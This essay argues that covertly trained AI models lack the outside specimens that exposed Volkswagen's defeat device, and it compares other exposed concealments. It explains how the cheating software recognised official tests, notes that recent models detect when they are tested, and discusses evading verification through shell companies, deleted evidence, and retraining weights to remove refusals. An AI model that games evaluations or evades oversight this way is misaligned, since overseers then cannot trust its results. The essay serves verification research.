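# Concealed products and concealed production: what corporate cheating cases imply for detecting covert AI training

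## The argument about hidden products and hidden training

Covert AI training means training an AI model in secret from an authority that forbids the work or requires the developer to declare it. Corporate cheating cases give some idea of how such training might be discovered. Volkswagen, for instance, sold diesel cars that polluted far more on the road than in official tests, and outsiders could obtain a car and measure its exhaust. If a developer keeps its model in-house, outsiders have nothing comparable to measure.

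No international ban on training frontier models (models at or near the highest capability of their time) is in force, though some national and EU rules put duties on developers. Bans have been proposed, and any ban would need a way to detect violations. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Interest has grown since. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in both the US and the UK. Later the same month, US lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders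 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. That week, world leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, replied for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, that the situation needs practical solutions.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. A new model's weights start out more or less random. The computer feeds the model examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this across an enormous body of data, usually for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, which takes far less hardware than training it did.

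The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, most of them released between 2023 and mid-2025. The largest known run in its figures, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

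A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a rule forbids or regulates training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared four proposals that name a figure and found that outright bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The 10^24 figure comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would also require approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22. The treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 for further training of models that existed before it. Nobody can recall the weights that developers have already published for many large models, but a state could still try to stop people from training them much further.

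The drafters would prefer to limit capability directly, but they use computation as a stand-in because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A fixed computation threshold becomes less effective over time. On the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^24 in a little over two years.

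### The premises

In premise 4 of the argument below, an "exposure channel" is a route by which evidence of hidden activity reaches someone outside the hider's control.

1. A company that sells a product puts specimens of it into the hands of people it does not control.
2. Many corporate concealments came to light because such people examined a specimen.
3. A developer that trains a model covertly need not sell it, or let any outsider download or query it.
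4. Covert training can therefore lack the exposure channel that specimens provide.
5. So an authority that wants to detect covert training has to rely on something else.

The argument has no known originator, though most of its parts have been published. The closest match is a remark in Scher (2026), *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research. One is to test models for capability gains that the declared computation and methods cannot explain. Scher points out that the testers need access to the model, so the method cannot work when development is entirely secret. The catalogue therefore lists it among the tools for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves. The tools it lists for finding covert projects, such as whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and search warrants, include no similar test.

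*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a study of how American and European rules treat models that a company uses only internally, supports premises 1 and 3 well. A model on the market generates evidence whether or not its developer cooperates, because users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. A model used only internally generates none of this evidence, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Epoch AI's search for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP shows how much outside knowledge depends on release. Its staff checked recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of public leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A model that outsiders can neither download nor query would appear in none of those places.

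The historical claim in premise 2 is shakier. "Many" does not mean "most", and plenty of frauds may have been exposed by an employee or a paper trail rather than by the product, even though it was on sale. Any list of scandals also has a selection bias, because it leaves out the concealments that never came to light. If specimens played only a small part in past exposures, not having them matters less for detecting covert training.

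Premise 4 says "can" because a developer may keep a model unsold only temporarily. A developer that wants revenue will eventually release something. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a guess of three to nine months for the typical delay between a frontier capability first existing and the public hearing of it. That delay would be tolerable for ordinary consumer protection. But a ban on training is meant to stop the model from existing at all, so discovering it nine months later is too late for that purpose, even if the discovery helps to punish somebody.

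The conclusion leaves open whether the other channels are better or worse than specimens. Verification researchers have been working without specimens for some time. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite images, customs data, inspections and chips that report their own location, none of which starts from a released model.

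### Three kinds of concealment

Talk of "hidden AI" runs together situations that leave very different evidence.

A concealed product is one with a *hidden property*. The company sells it openly but conceals something unlawful about how it behaves, as Volkswagen did. Because the evidence is in the product itself, anyone with the product and the right instrument can in principle demonstrate the offence.

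A developer can also release a product openly but use a *hidden method* to make it. For example, a company might publish a model but understate the computation used to train it, or train it with techniques that a treaty forbids. Outsiders can examine the model, but the offence lies in how the company trained it, which they have to infer. Epoch AI makes a similar inference for honest developers who don't publish their figures, estimating training computation from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose true figures are public, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The method gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, but the true figure is 1.0 × 10^24. Under a ban starting at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, that error would make an innocent developer look guilty. Such an estimate is a good reason to question a developer, but it is too inaccurate to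 be a sound basis for a penalty.

Another case is *secret production* of something the maker never sells. Outsiders then have neither the product to examine nor a record of how the developer made it. The argument above is about this case and applies only weakly to a hidden method. Secret production and hidden methods both count as concealed production, which means making something in secret, whether or not it is sold.

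### Five links in an exposure

For any of these secrets to come out, five things have to happen. The activity has to leave a trace, and the trace has to reach an outsider. The outsider needs some idea of what an honest company's trace would look like. Someone has to be able to attribute the trace to a particular actor, and someone has to act on it. Even if each step has an independent 80% chance of happening, all five will happen only about a third of the time. A product on sale partly overcomes this because each of its thousands of buyers provides another chance of exposure.

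Secret training uses electricity, gives off heat, occupies a building and employs people who know about it, so it leaves traces. But somebody has to go looking for a hidden data centre, whereas a carmaker that cheats delivers the evidence to its customers in the cars it sells.

A standard is harder to apply to AI than to cars, even when there is a specimen to test. A car's emissions can be measured on a test rig and compared with a numerical limit. With AI models, Scher notes, the field has no strong basis for predicting how much capability a given amount of computation should produce, and recent models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A surprisingly good result can therefore only prompt further investigation. A compute threshold is a clearer standard on paper, but an outsider still has to estimate FLOP from indirect evidence such as a warm roof or a large electricity bill.

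A car is easy to trace to its maker because it carries the maker's badge. A cluster of chips can be harder to trace because it may belong to a shell company, and Wasil and colleagues list shell companies among the ways to evade financial monitoring.

The last link, enforcement, gets the least attention. Koopmanschap and Barten explicitly end their analysis at detection, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves enforcement out of scope. Yet enforcement can fail even when the evidence is sound. The AI Futures Project essay describes a company that takes the US president into its confidence before anyone can leak. When an employee later blows the whistle, the official who receives the evidence already knows the secret, and his first thought is that the employee is a traitor.

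### Who might train in secret

Most of the verification literature focuses on states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that governments spend billions of dollars on AI projects and may spend billions more on evading detection. Scher also considers established AI companies, which are generally law-abiding, and rogue academics or poorly funded researchers with ideological motives. Wealthy individuals and criminal groups get little attention.

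A company's motives are the easiest to reconstruct. According to the AI Futures Project essay, the leaders of an advanced project would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, push rivals to race harder, and lead the government to shut them down. The essay compares them with the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to hide from the Soviet Union. A company also doesn't need customers to profit from a model. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and they argue that firms have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for such work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) treats this internal use as a key source of both the benefits and the risks of frontier AI.

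Who else could afford it depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. Hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, those chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The times below assume the same price per chip and an average of half the chip's rated speed. The prices cover only the chips, not the building, power supply or staff.

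| H100s | Price of the chips | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 4 years | 40 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 3 weeks | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 2 days | 3 weeks | 6 years |
| 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

For a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the suspects are states and a handful of very large companies, but for one of 10^24 FLOP they include anyone with $31 million for chips, the skill to use them and a month to run them. A wealthy individual might do it because they believe the ban is wrong, or because they want the power of owning a model nobody else is allowed to build.

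Criminal groups would value a model that never refuses a request, since developers train the models they release to refuse harmful requests. But a gang has little reason to train such a model from scratch when it can download published weights and retrain them. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about five months at half speed to reach the treaty's limit of 10^23 operations for that kind of retraining.

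## How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Starting in 2008, Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that kept their pollution low during official tests and let it rise on the road. The public learned about the software in September 2015, after a university team had driven two of the cars around California with measuring instruments on board. The case fits the argument about specimens well, because it began with outsiders testing a product that anyone could buy. But the explanation for the high emissions came from a Volkswagen employee more than two years after the road tests, while regulators were threatening to block the next year's models.

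### The official test and the software

A carmaker may not sell a model in the US until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified it, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issues its own certificates for that state. The Volkswagen case concerned nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and which diesel engines produce in larger amounts than petrol engines. In the standard laboratory test, a driver follows a published pattern of speeds while the car's driven wheels turn on rollers. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the main US pattern, which lasts 1,877 seconds, covers just under 18 km and peaks at 91 km/h. The limit for the cars in this case was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

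In 2006 Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the US market, where a much stricter limit on nitrogen oxides was about to take full effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limit with a car that enough Americans would buy. So they had the engineers write software that recognised the published speed patterns used in emissions tests, an idea borrowed from Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi. When the car's movements matched a pattern, the car ran in what the engineers called "dyno" mode and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in a mode that made the emission controls much less effective, and it emitted up to 35 times the limit. Such software is known in US law as a defeat device. Some engineers objected that autumn, and a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught. Volkswagen admitted all this in its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice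 Department.

In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. The engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could bear for long. They made the software also check whether the steering wheel was moving, which would show that the car was on a real road, since nobody steers a car on rollers. A supervisor approved the change in about April 2013. Volkswagen built it into new cars and later added it to cars that customers already owned through software updates during maintenance, telling owners and regulators that the update was an improvement. The EPA's later public notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, listed the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure among the software's inputs.

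### Three diesels on California roads

A portable emissions measurement system is a set of gas analysers carried in a car to sample its exhaust during ordinary driving. It works against software like Volkswagen's because the car is actually on the road. US rules required on-road checks of heavy-duty engines but not of passenger cars. In Europe, scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research arm, had already used such systems in diesel cars and found nitrogen oxides at four to seven times the legal limits on average.

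The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, then hired a team at West Virginia University to try the same thing with three diesels sold in the US. The team tested the vehicles between March and May 2013 and reported in May 2014. The published study calls them only Vehicles A, B and C. *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* (Thiruvengadam, 2019), a set of slides by a team member, identifies them as a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5.

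The team rented two of the cars and got the Passat from a private owner. They scanned each car's computer for fault codes and found none. They then drove all three over five fixed routes: a highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road with about 1,000 metres of climbing. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. They tested the two Volkswagens on rollers at CARB's laboratory, where they could compare their portable instruments with the laboratory's.

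| Car | Source | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes | Nitrogen oxides on CARB's rollers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Rental agency | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Private owner | 5 to 20 times the limit | A little over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | Rental agency | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | No CARB test in this study |

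On these figures, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road as on the rollers. Some gap would be normal, since real driving is rougher than the official pattern. But the downtown Los Angeles route was nearly the same one that engineers had used decades earlier to develop that pattern, and the Jetta still emitted at least 15 times the limit there. The road tests also started with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, because they are usually highest after a cold start. The team found one innocent cause of extra pollution in the Jetta, its soot filter, which raised nitrogen oxides by 19% to 90% when it cleaned itself. That increase is far too small to explain the result.

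The results depended heavily on the choice of roads. The BMW did worse on the mountain than the Passat did on its best route, so a team that tested only in the mountains might have suspected all three cars. The Passat averaged six times the limit over the whole Seattle trip but met the limit on flat highway with the cruise control set to 120 km/h, so testing only on flat highways might have cleared it.

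Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and limited their conclusions to the three cars they had tested. Thiruvengadam later stressed that the team had not found a defeat device and could not have identified one from three cars' data. In his account, the team started the discovery and CARB completed it.

### From the report to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in about March 2014. By the end of April, an internal presentation had set out the fines per car the company could face if regulators found the software. Oliver Schmidt, who ran US environmental compliance, wrote to a colleague that they should first decide whether to be honest. "If we are not honest, everything stays as it is," he added, in an email that Thiruvengadam reproduces.

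Volkswagen's supervisors chose to appear cooperative while keeping the secret. CARB, working with the EPA, ran its own further tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In October 2014 Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In December, after telling the regulators that the problem was a software fault that a recall could fix, it announced a voluntary recall. It kept offering fixes and explanations through the first half of 2015. The regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models.

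On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment at a meeting with CARB the next day. At the meeting, an employee disobeyed the script and told the regulators that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September. The regulators announced the violations on 18 September in CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* (2015) reported the first official count, roughly 482,000 US cars with the 2.0-litre engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* (2016) gives later counts of about 499,000 of these cars, plus 85,000 with a 3.0-litre engine. The software was reportedly in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

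Volkswagen sold the rigged cars for about seven years before the public found out, including sixteen months after the West Virginia team had submitted its report. A delay that long would defeat the purpose of a ban on AI training.

### Where the chain was strong

The first two of the five links, a trace and an outsider it reaches, were easy to establish in this case. The trace was the exhaust, which the cars emitted on ordinary trips all over the country. To get access to it, an outsider only had to rent a car and fit the instruments.

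The road results could be judged against an unusually good standard. The law set a numerical limit, so nobody had to argue about how much pollution was too much. The same two cars had met that limit on the rollers, so broken parts were not an easy excuse. The BMW had also met it on most of the roads, and the Congressional Research Service inferred that compliance did not seem beyond the technology.

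Testers knew who had made the car, but high emissions on the road did not prove that the maker had cheated. Many other diesels also polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, and a company could blame hills, traffic or exhaust temperatures. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of September 2016, the ICCT had found other makes over the limits in real driving, but only Volkswagen stood accused in the affair of using defeat devices. Volkswagen's whole defence in 2014 and 2015 relied on the fact that a bad road result was not proof of deception.

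The regulators' best leverage was the certificate Volkswagen needed for each new model year, because the company could not stall indefinitely without losing sales. The criminal penalty came later. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $2.8 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Selling a product gives an authority both a specimen to test and an approval to withhold. A developer with no plans to sell its model doesn't need that approval, so an authority would have to find leverage elsewhere, perhaps in the supply of chips or electricity.

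### How much was luck

The people who started the road tests hoped to show that American diesels were clean. The ICCT wanted evidence for European legislators that low nitrogen oxide emissions were feasible, and cars built to the tighter US limits seemed a good place to find it. Horiba, which made the portable gas analysers, first contacted the university team, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options, and received about $69,000. Thiruvengadam believes that "serendipity played a major role".

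Chance had less to do with two of the three cars being Volkswagens. The Jetta, Passat and Golf made up more than half of the diesel passenger cars sold in the US in 2014. At that share, three diesels picked at random would include at least one of these models more than seven times out of eight.

The team did not need luck to get the cars, because Volkswagen had no say in who rented a Jetta or borrowed a Passat. The company also had no chance to prepare those particular cars for testing. Regulators did not have to trust a small university project, because they could test other cars of the same models themselves. Interest in road testing was also growing. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) published an analysis of 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, which combined the West Virginia results with European data from other organisations. Without the West Virginia project, somebody would probably still have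 put portable instruments in an American Volkswagen within a few years.

The ICCT's tests exposed Volkswagen even though nobody involved suspected it of cheating. People test products on the market for many reasons, such as to compare technologies, write a review or win an argument about European law, and they occasionally discover fraud by accident. A covertly trained AI model that isn't sold is unlikely to be discovered this way, so anyone who finds one will probably have been looking for it.

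### The arithmetic of many testers

The seven-in-eight figure comes from a formula that applies to testers as well as to cars. Suppose that each tester has a probability p of finding a fault. Each one then misses it with probability 1 - p. If their chances are independent, all n of them miss it with probability (1 - p)^n. The chance that at least one tester finds the fault is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n

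If any one tester has only a 1% chance of finding a hidden fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 63% with a hundred independent testers and 95% with three hundred. Selling a product widely lets many people test it, so a company can be very good at hiding a fault and still be caught.

Volkswagen hid its cheating for seven years because far fewer people could independently test its cars than owned them. Hardly any of the half a million owners had a gas analyser. They also had little reason to complain, since weaker emission controls could give them better performance and fuel economy.

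Official testers had the equipment, but they all used standard laboratory procedures, which Volkswagen's software was designed to recognise. Carmakers had to test cars already in use and report the results to the EPA, which also tested a few dozen cars a year, choosing some at random and others because of complaints or odd data. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, found that neither programme had flagged a problem with the Volkswagens. European authorities, who did more of their testing before cars went on sale, also missed the problem.

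Suppose each tester still has a 1% chance of finding the fault, but they all use the same method. There is a 20% chance that the method can reveal the fault at all, and if it can, each tester has a 5% chance of finding it. A hundred testers now have only a 20% chance of catching the fault, instead of 63%. Adding a thousand more makes almost no difference, because there is an 80% chance that the method can't reveal the fault, however many people use it. Volkswagen's engineers had pushed the chance that the standard method would work close to zero, so a single unfamiliar test was more useful for catching them than any number of repeats of the standard one.

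Regulators responded quickly. On 25 September 2015, a week after the public notice, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices from then on (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). CARB told carmakers that it would use enhanced test procedures on modern diesels. The West Virginia group later compared road and roller results for five Fiat Chrysler diesels in *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder.

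### The evidence left in the cars

In the days around the admission, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents. Several had understood a company lawyer to be suggesting the deletions, just before an order to preserve files took effect. Volkswagen later recovered many of the documents, but even if all of them had been lost, the software would still have been in hundreds of thousands of cars that the company had already sold. By contrast, a developer that holds the only copies of an unsold AI model can delete both the model and the documents about it.

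CARB relied on a false assurance when it approved the 3.0-litre cars. In January 2015 it refused to certify the 2016 models with this engine until Audi, which had developed it, confirmed that they did not share the problem found in the cars with smaller engines. Audi employees falsely confirmed this in a presentation in March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

After the September notice, the EPA set out to test every 2015 and 2016 diesel passenger model on the US market. CARB joined the EPA and Environment Canada in testing the 3.0-litre cars, according to CARB's *Volkswagen Information & Document Archive*. By 2 November, about six weeks after the first notice, the regulators had evidence of defeat devices in a Volkswagen Touareg, a Porsche Cayenne and several Audis. They set out this evidence in CARB's *Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*.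 The EPA said these cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to nine times the limit.

Volkswagen denied the allegation the same day. On 19 November Audi admitted to the EPA that the cars had at least three undisclosed functions affecting emissions, and conceded under questioning that one of them was a defeat device. The companies also told the regulators that the problem extended to every 3.0-litre diesel since the 2009 model year, and CARB announced this the following day. In July 2016 Audi conceded that elements of two of the undisclosed functions met the legal definition of a defeat device.

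The same regulator had now dealt with the same engine twice in one year. It made no progress in March, when it relied on the maker's word, but in the autumn it tested the cars and had its evidence within weeks, despite the maker's denial. This better supports the value of testing the product itself than the more famous half of the case, where a confession came before the regulators had proved anything. However, the regulators had a large advantage over the West Virginia team, because by then they knew what kind of software they were looking for.

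## How other corporate concealments came to light

The Volkswagen case alone cannot show how often corporate cheating is discovered by examining a company's product. Three economists counted how large corporate frauds in the United States came to light and found that customers and competitors revealed very few of them. This weakens the premise that outsiders exposed many concealments by examining a specimen, although most of the frauds counted were lies to investors, so the count is less relevant to rigged goods. Secret production has been discovered in more unusual ways, including through air samples from Hawaii and a bad smell near Mount Fuji.

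### Who reveals large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started from 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders had brought against companies. They kept US companies with at least $750 million in assets and removed suits that looked frivolous, such as those that a court dismissed or that settled for under $3 million. That left 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. ("Alleged" because such suits nearly always settle before a verdict.)

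"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" draws on about 800 news articles per case to identify who set the exposure in motion, which was often not the person who became famous for it. It credits the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Short-sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, may prefer to stay anonymous, so the paper credits them if bets against a company had risen far above normal in the three months before the news.

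In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own managers or directors revealed the fraud. The other 152 divide as follows.

| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short-sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 20 | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 10 | 6.6% |
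| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Clients and competitors, the people most likely to have the product, revealed seven frauds. Their share falls to 1.8% when cases are weighted by the fines and settlements that followed. Industry regulators, such as the drug and aviation agencies, also examine products, so some of their 20 cases may have begun that way. Even if all of them did, the two groups together would account for only 18% of cases.

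This is weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, because testing a product cannot reveal a false balance sheet. In only 35% of the cases had the company failed to tell investors about some other offence, as when the auction house Sotheby's did not disclose that it was fixing prices. Most of the rest concerned the company's finances. In a similar count of cases involving unsafe or illegal goods, customers and testers might account for a much larger share of the discoveries.

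The study is more useful for explaining why some people find frauds and others don't. Employees, analysts and industry regulators pick up relevant information in their normal work, whereas a lawyer or short-seller has to look for it. The economists estimated that a potential detector without inside access was about 15 percentage points less likely to reveal a fraud. The difference disappeared when they weighted the cases by size, which suggests that outsiders will undertake an expensive investigation if the fraud is big enough. The table may also undercount the frauds that employees helped reveal, because the economists credited a newspaper whenever its story named no other source, and some of those stories may have started with a private tip from someone inside the company.

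### The frauds that stay hidden

These figures cover only frauds that were discovered. The same three economists later estimated how many never are by studying what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in the wake of the Enron scandal. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Its clients suddenly had to find new auditors, who had every reason to check the books carefully, and journalists and short-sellers looked among the former clients for another Enron. Frauds that had started before anyone expected this scrutiny became much more likely to be discovered.

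The method rests on two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, which the economists checked against several measures of suspicious accounting. The other is that the extra scrutiny brought out every fraud among them. If both hold, the share of frauds that comes to light in normal times is

share of other companies with an exposed fraud ÷ share of former Andersen clients with an exposed fraud

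Suppose frauds came to light at 9% of the former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies. Since the two groups were equally likely to commit fraud, 9% of the other companies must have been committing it too, and ordinary scrutiny caught a third of those frauds.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and surfaced by the end of 2003. The estimated share of frauds that come out depended on the definition of fraud, ranging from 29% for frauds that auditors detected to 52% for cases that led to enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They calculate that about 10% of large public companies are committing securities fraud in an average year.

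The second assumption is surely too strong, since even eager auditors miss some frauds. Correcting it would lower the estimate, so one-third is better read as an upper limit. A check on later years also supports the result. Between 2004 and 2006, after the special attention had faded, frauds surfaced at about the same rate in both groups. That would not have happened if Andersen's clients had simply been more prone to fraud.

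These companies had auditors, analysts and shareholders watching them, and most of their frauds still stayed hidden. No comparable estimate exists for secret production, and a list of exposed cases isn't enough to produce one. If outsiders exposed 60 of 100 companies selling rigged products and five of another 100 running secret plants, the historical record would contain 65 cases, nearly all involving products. If only ten secret plants had ever existed and outsiders had exposed five of them, the record would look the same, but the chance of discovering a secret plant would be 50% instead of 5%. Correcting this selection bias requires an independent measure of the total, including the cases nobody caught, rather than more exposed cases.

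The exposed cases are probably also unusual in other ways. A secret plant that leaks, injures someone or employs a chemist who talks about it is more likely to be recorded than one that is small, clean and well run. The known cases therefore make secret producers look clumsier than they are on average.

### First evidence in five cases

Individual cases can still show what kind of evidence came first. Of the five below, two involve a product or service on sale, one is a financial fraud and two involve secret production. They illustrate different routes to discovery and are not a statistical sample.

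| Case | What outsiders could buy | First evidence | Who noticed it | From start to public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine in Chinese milk | The milk | Kidney stones in babies | Parents and doctors | At least 9 months |
| Theranos blood tests | Test results, but not the machine | Accounts from staff | Employees and a reporter | About 2 years from first sales |
| Enron | Shares | The company's published accounts | A newspaper | About 4 years |
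| CFC-11 | Insulating foam | Excess gas in remote air | Atmospheric scientists | About 5 years |
| Aum Shinrikyo's sarin | Nothing | A sarin attack, a smell and residue in soil | Victims, neighbours and police chemists | About 14 months from the first batch |

The milk case is the closest to Volkswagen's. Suppliers in China watered down raw milk, which lowers its protein content, and then added melamine, an industrial chemical used to make plastics. Buyers checked protein by measuring nitrogen, and melamine is rich in nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed. Like Volkswagen's software, the trick worked against one standard test, and any laboratory that tested for melamine could have found it. There had been a warning in 2007, when melamine in Chinese wheat gluten killed cats and dogs in the United States.

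Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the infant formula scandal, began receiving complaints in December 2007, and its own tests had confirmed melamine in the formula by the start of August 2008. The public learned of it that September, after the formula had been in use for months. In all, six babies died and about 300,000 fell ill. The contamination came to light because it injured the people who consumed the product.

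The Theranos case shows that selling a product may reveal little about it. The company said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, and from 2013 it sold them to the public through Walgreens pharmacies. It ran most of the tests on other manufacturers' machines, and its own device was unreliable. Customers received a sheet of numbers. A wrong result looked like a medical problem, and finding the error meant paying a second laboratory to repeat the test.

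Some doctors became suspicious of odd results from Theranos. But the account that brought down the company, by John Carreyrou in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015, depended on former employees who knew which machines ran the tests. Carreyrou checked what they had told him by having his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and several results disagreed. Only staff could see which machines the company used, however many tests outsiders ordered.

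### A banned gas that kept appearing in the air

The CFC-11 case is more encouraging for detecting secret production, because outsiders found it without an informant and without examining anything the makers sold. CFC-11, or trichlorofluoromethane, was once a common refrigerant and blowing agent (the gas that makes the bubbles in insulating foam). Because it destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, countries agreed under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, to end production by 2010. The production they reported had been close to zero since 2006.

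CFC-11 did not vanish from the air when reported production stopped. About 1.4 million tonnes of it remained in old products in 2008, mostly in foam, and it leaks out slowly. Scientists expected those leaks to dwindle and the concentration in the air to fall faster and faster. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that it was doing the opposite. At the remote stations of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the concentration fell by 2.1 ± 0.3 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017 it fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2 a year. (The ± figures in this case are one standard deviation.)

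A slower decline could have an innocent cause. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the stratosphere, so the gas would last longer if winds carried less of it there. The team therefore compared concentrations in the two hemispheres. Most industry is in the Northern Hemisphere, and air takes time to cross the equator, so new emissions should widen the difference between north and south. That difference had grown by 50%. In simulations with constant emissions, changes in the winds never produced such an increase.

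Air samples from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii narrowed the search further. In autumn, air from eastern Asia regularly reaches the mountain carrying other industrial gases. After 2012, CFC-11 rose in the samples whenever those gases did, which had not happened before. This was good evidence that the emissions came from eastern Asia, but the observatory was thousands of kilometres away, so its samples could not identify the province or factory responsible.

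The team calculated that global emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about 25%, to 67,000 tonnes a year. Their more detailed simulations suggested that the true increase might be as little as half of that, because the winds had changed somewhat. The remaining explanation was new production that nobody had reported. For old foam to explain the increase, its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions in the United States, where many old buildings contain the foam, had been falling. The paper came out in May 2018, about five years after the increase began.

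### From the air to the factories

By 25 June, UN Environment (2018) was reporting that investigations by the New York Times and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), pointed to China as a main source. The EIA published its evidence in July, summarised in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*. Eighteen companies in ten provinces had confirmed that they used CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told the investigators that most of China's foam industry did the same, because the banned gas was cheaper and made better foam.

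Many of the people involved made little effort to hide. According to Scientific American's *Mystery Solved*, some firms offered the gas for sale online, and some boasted that local officials telephoned them before government inspectors arrived. What China's factories were doing was common knowledge within the trade, but it was hidden where it mattered, from the people responsible for enforcing the treaty.

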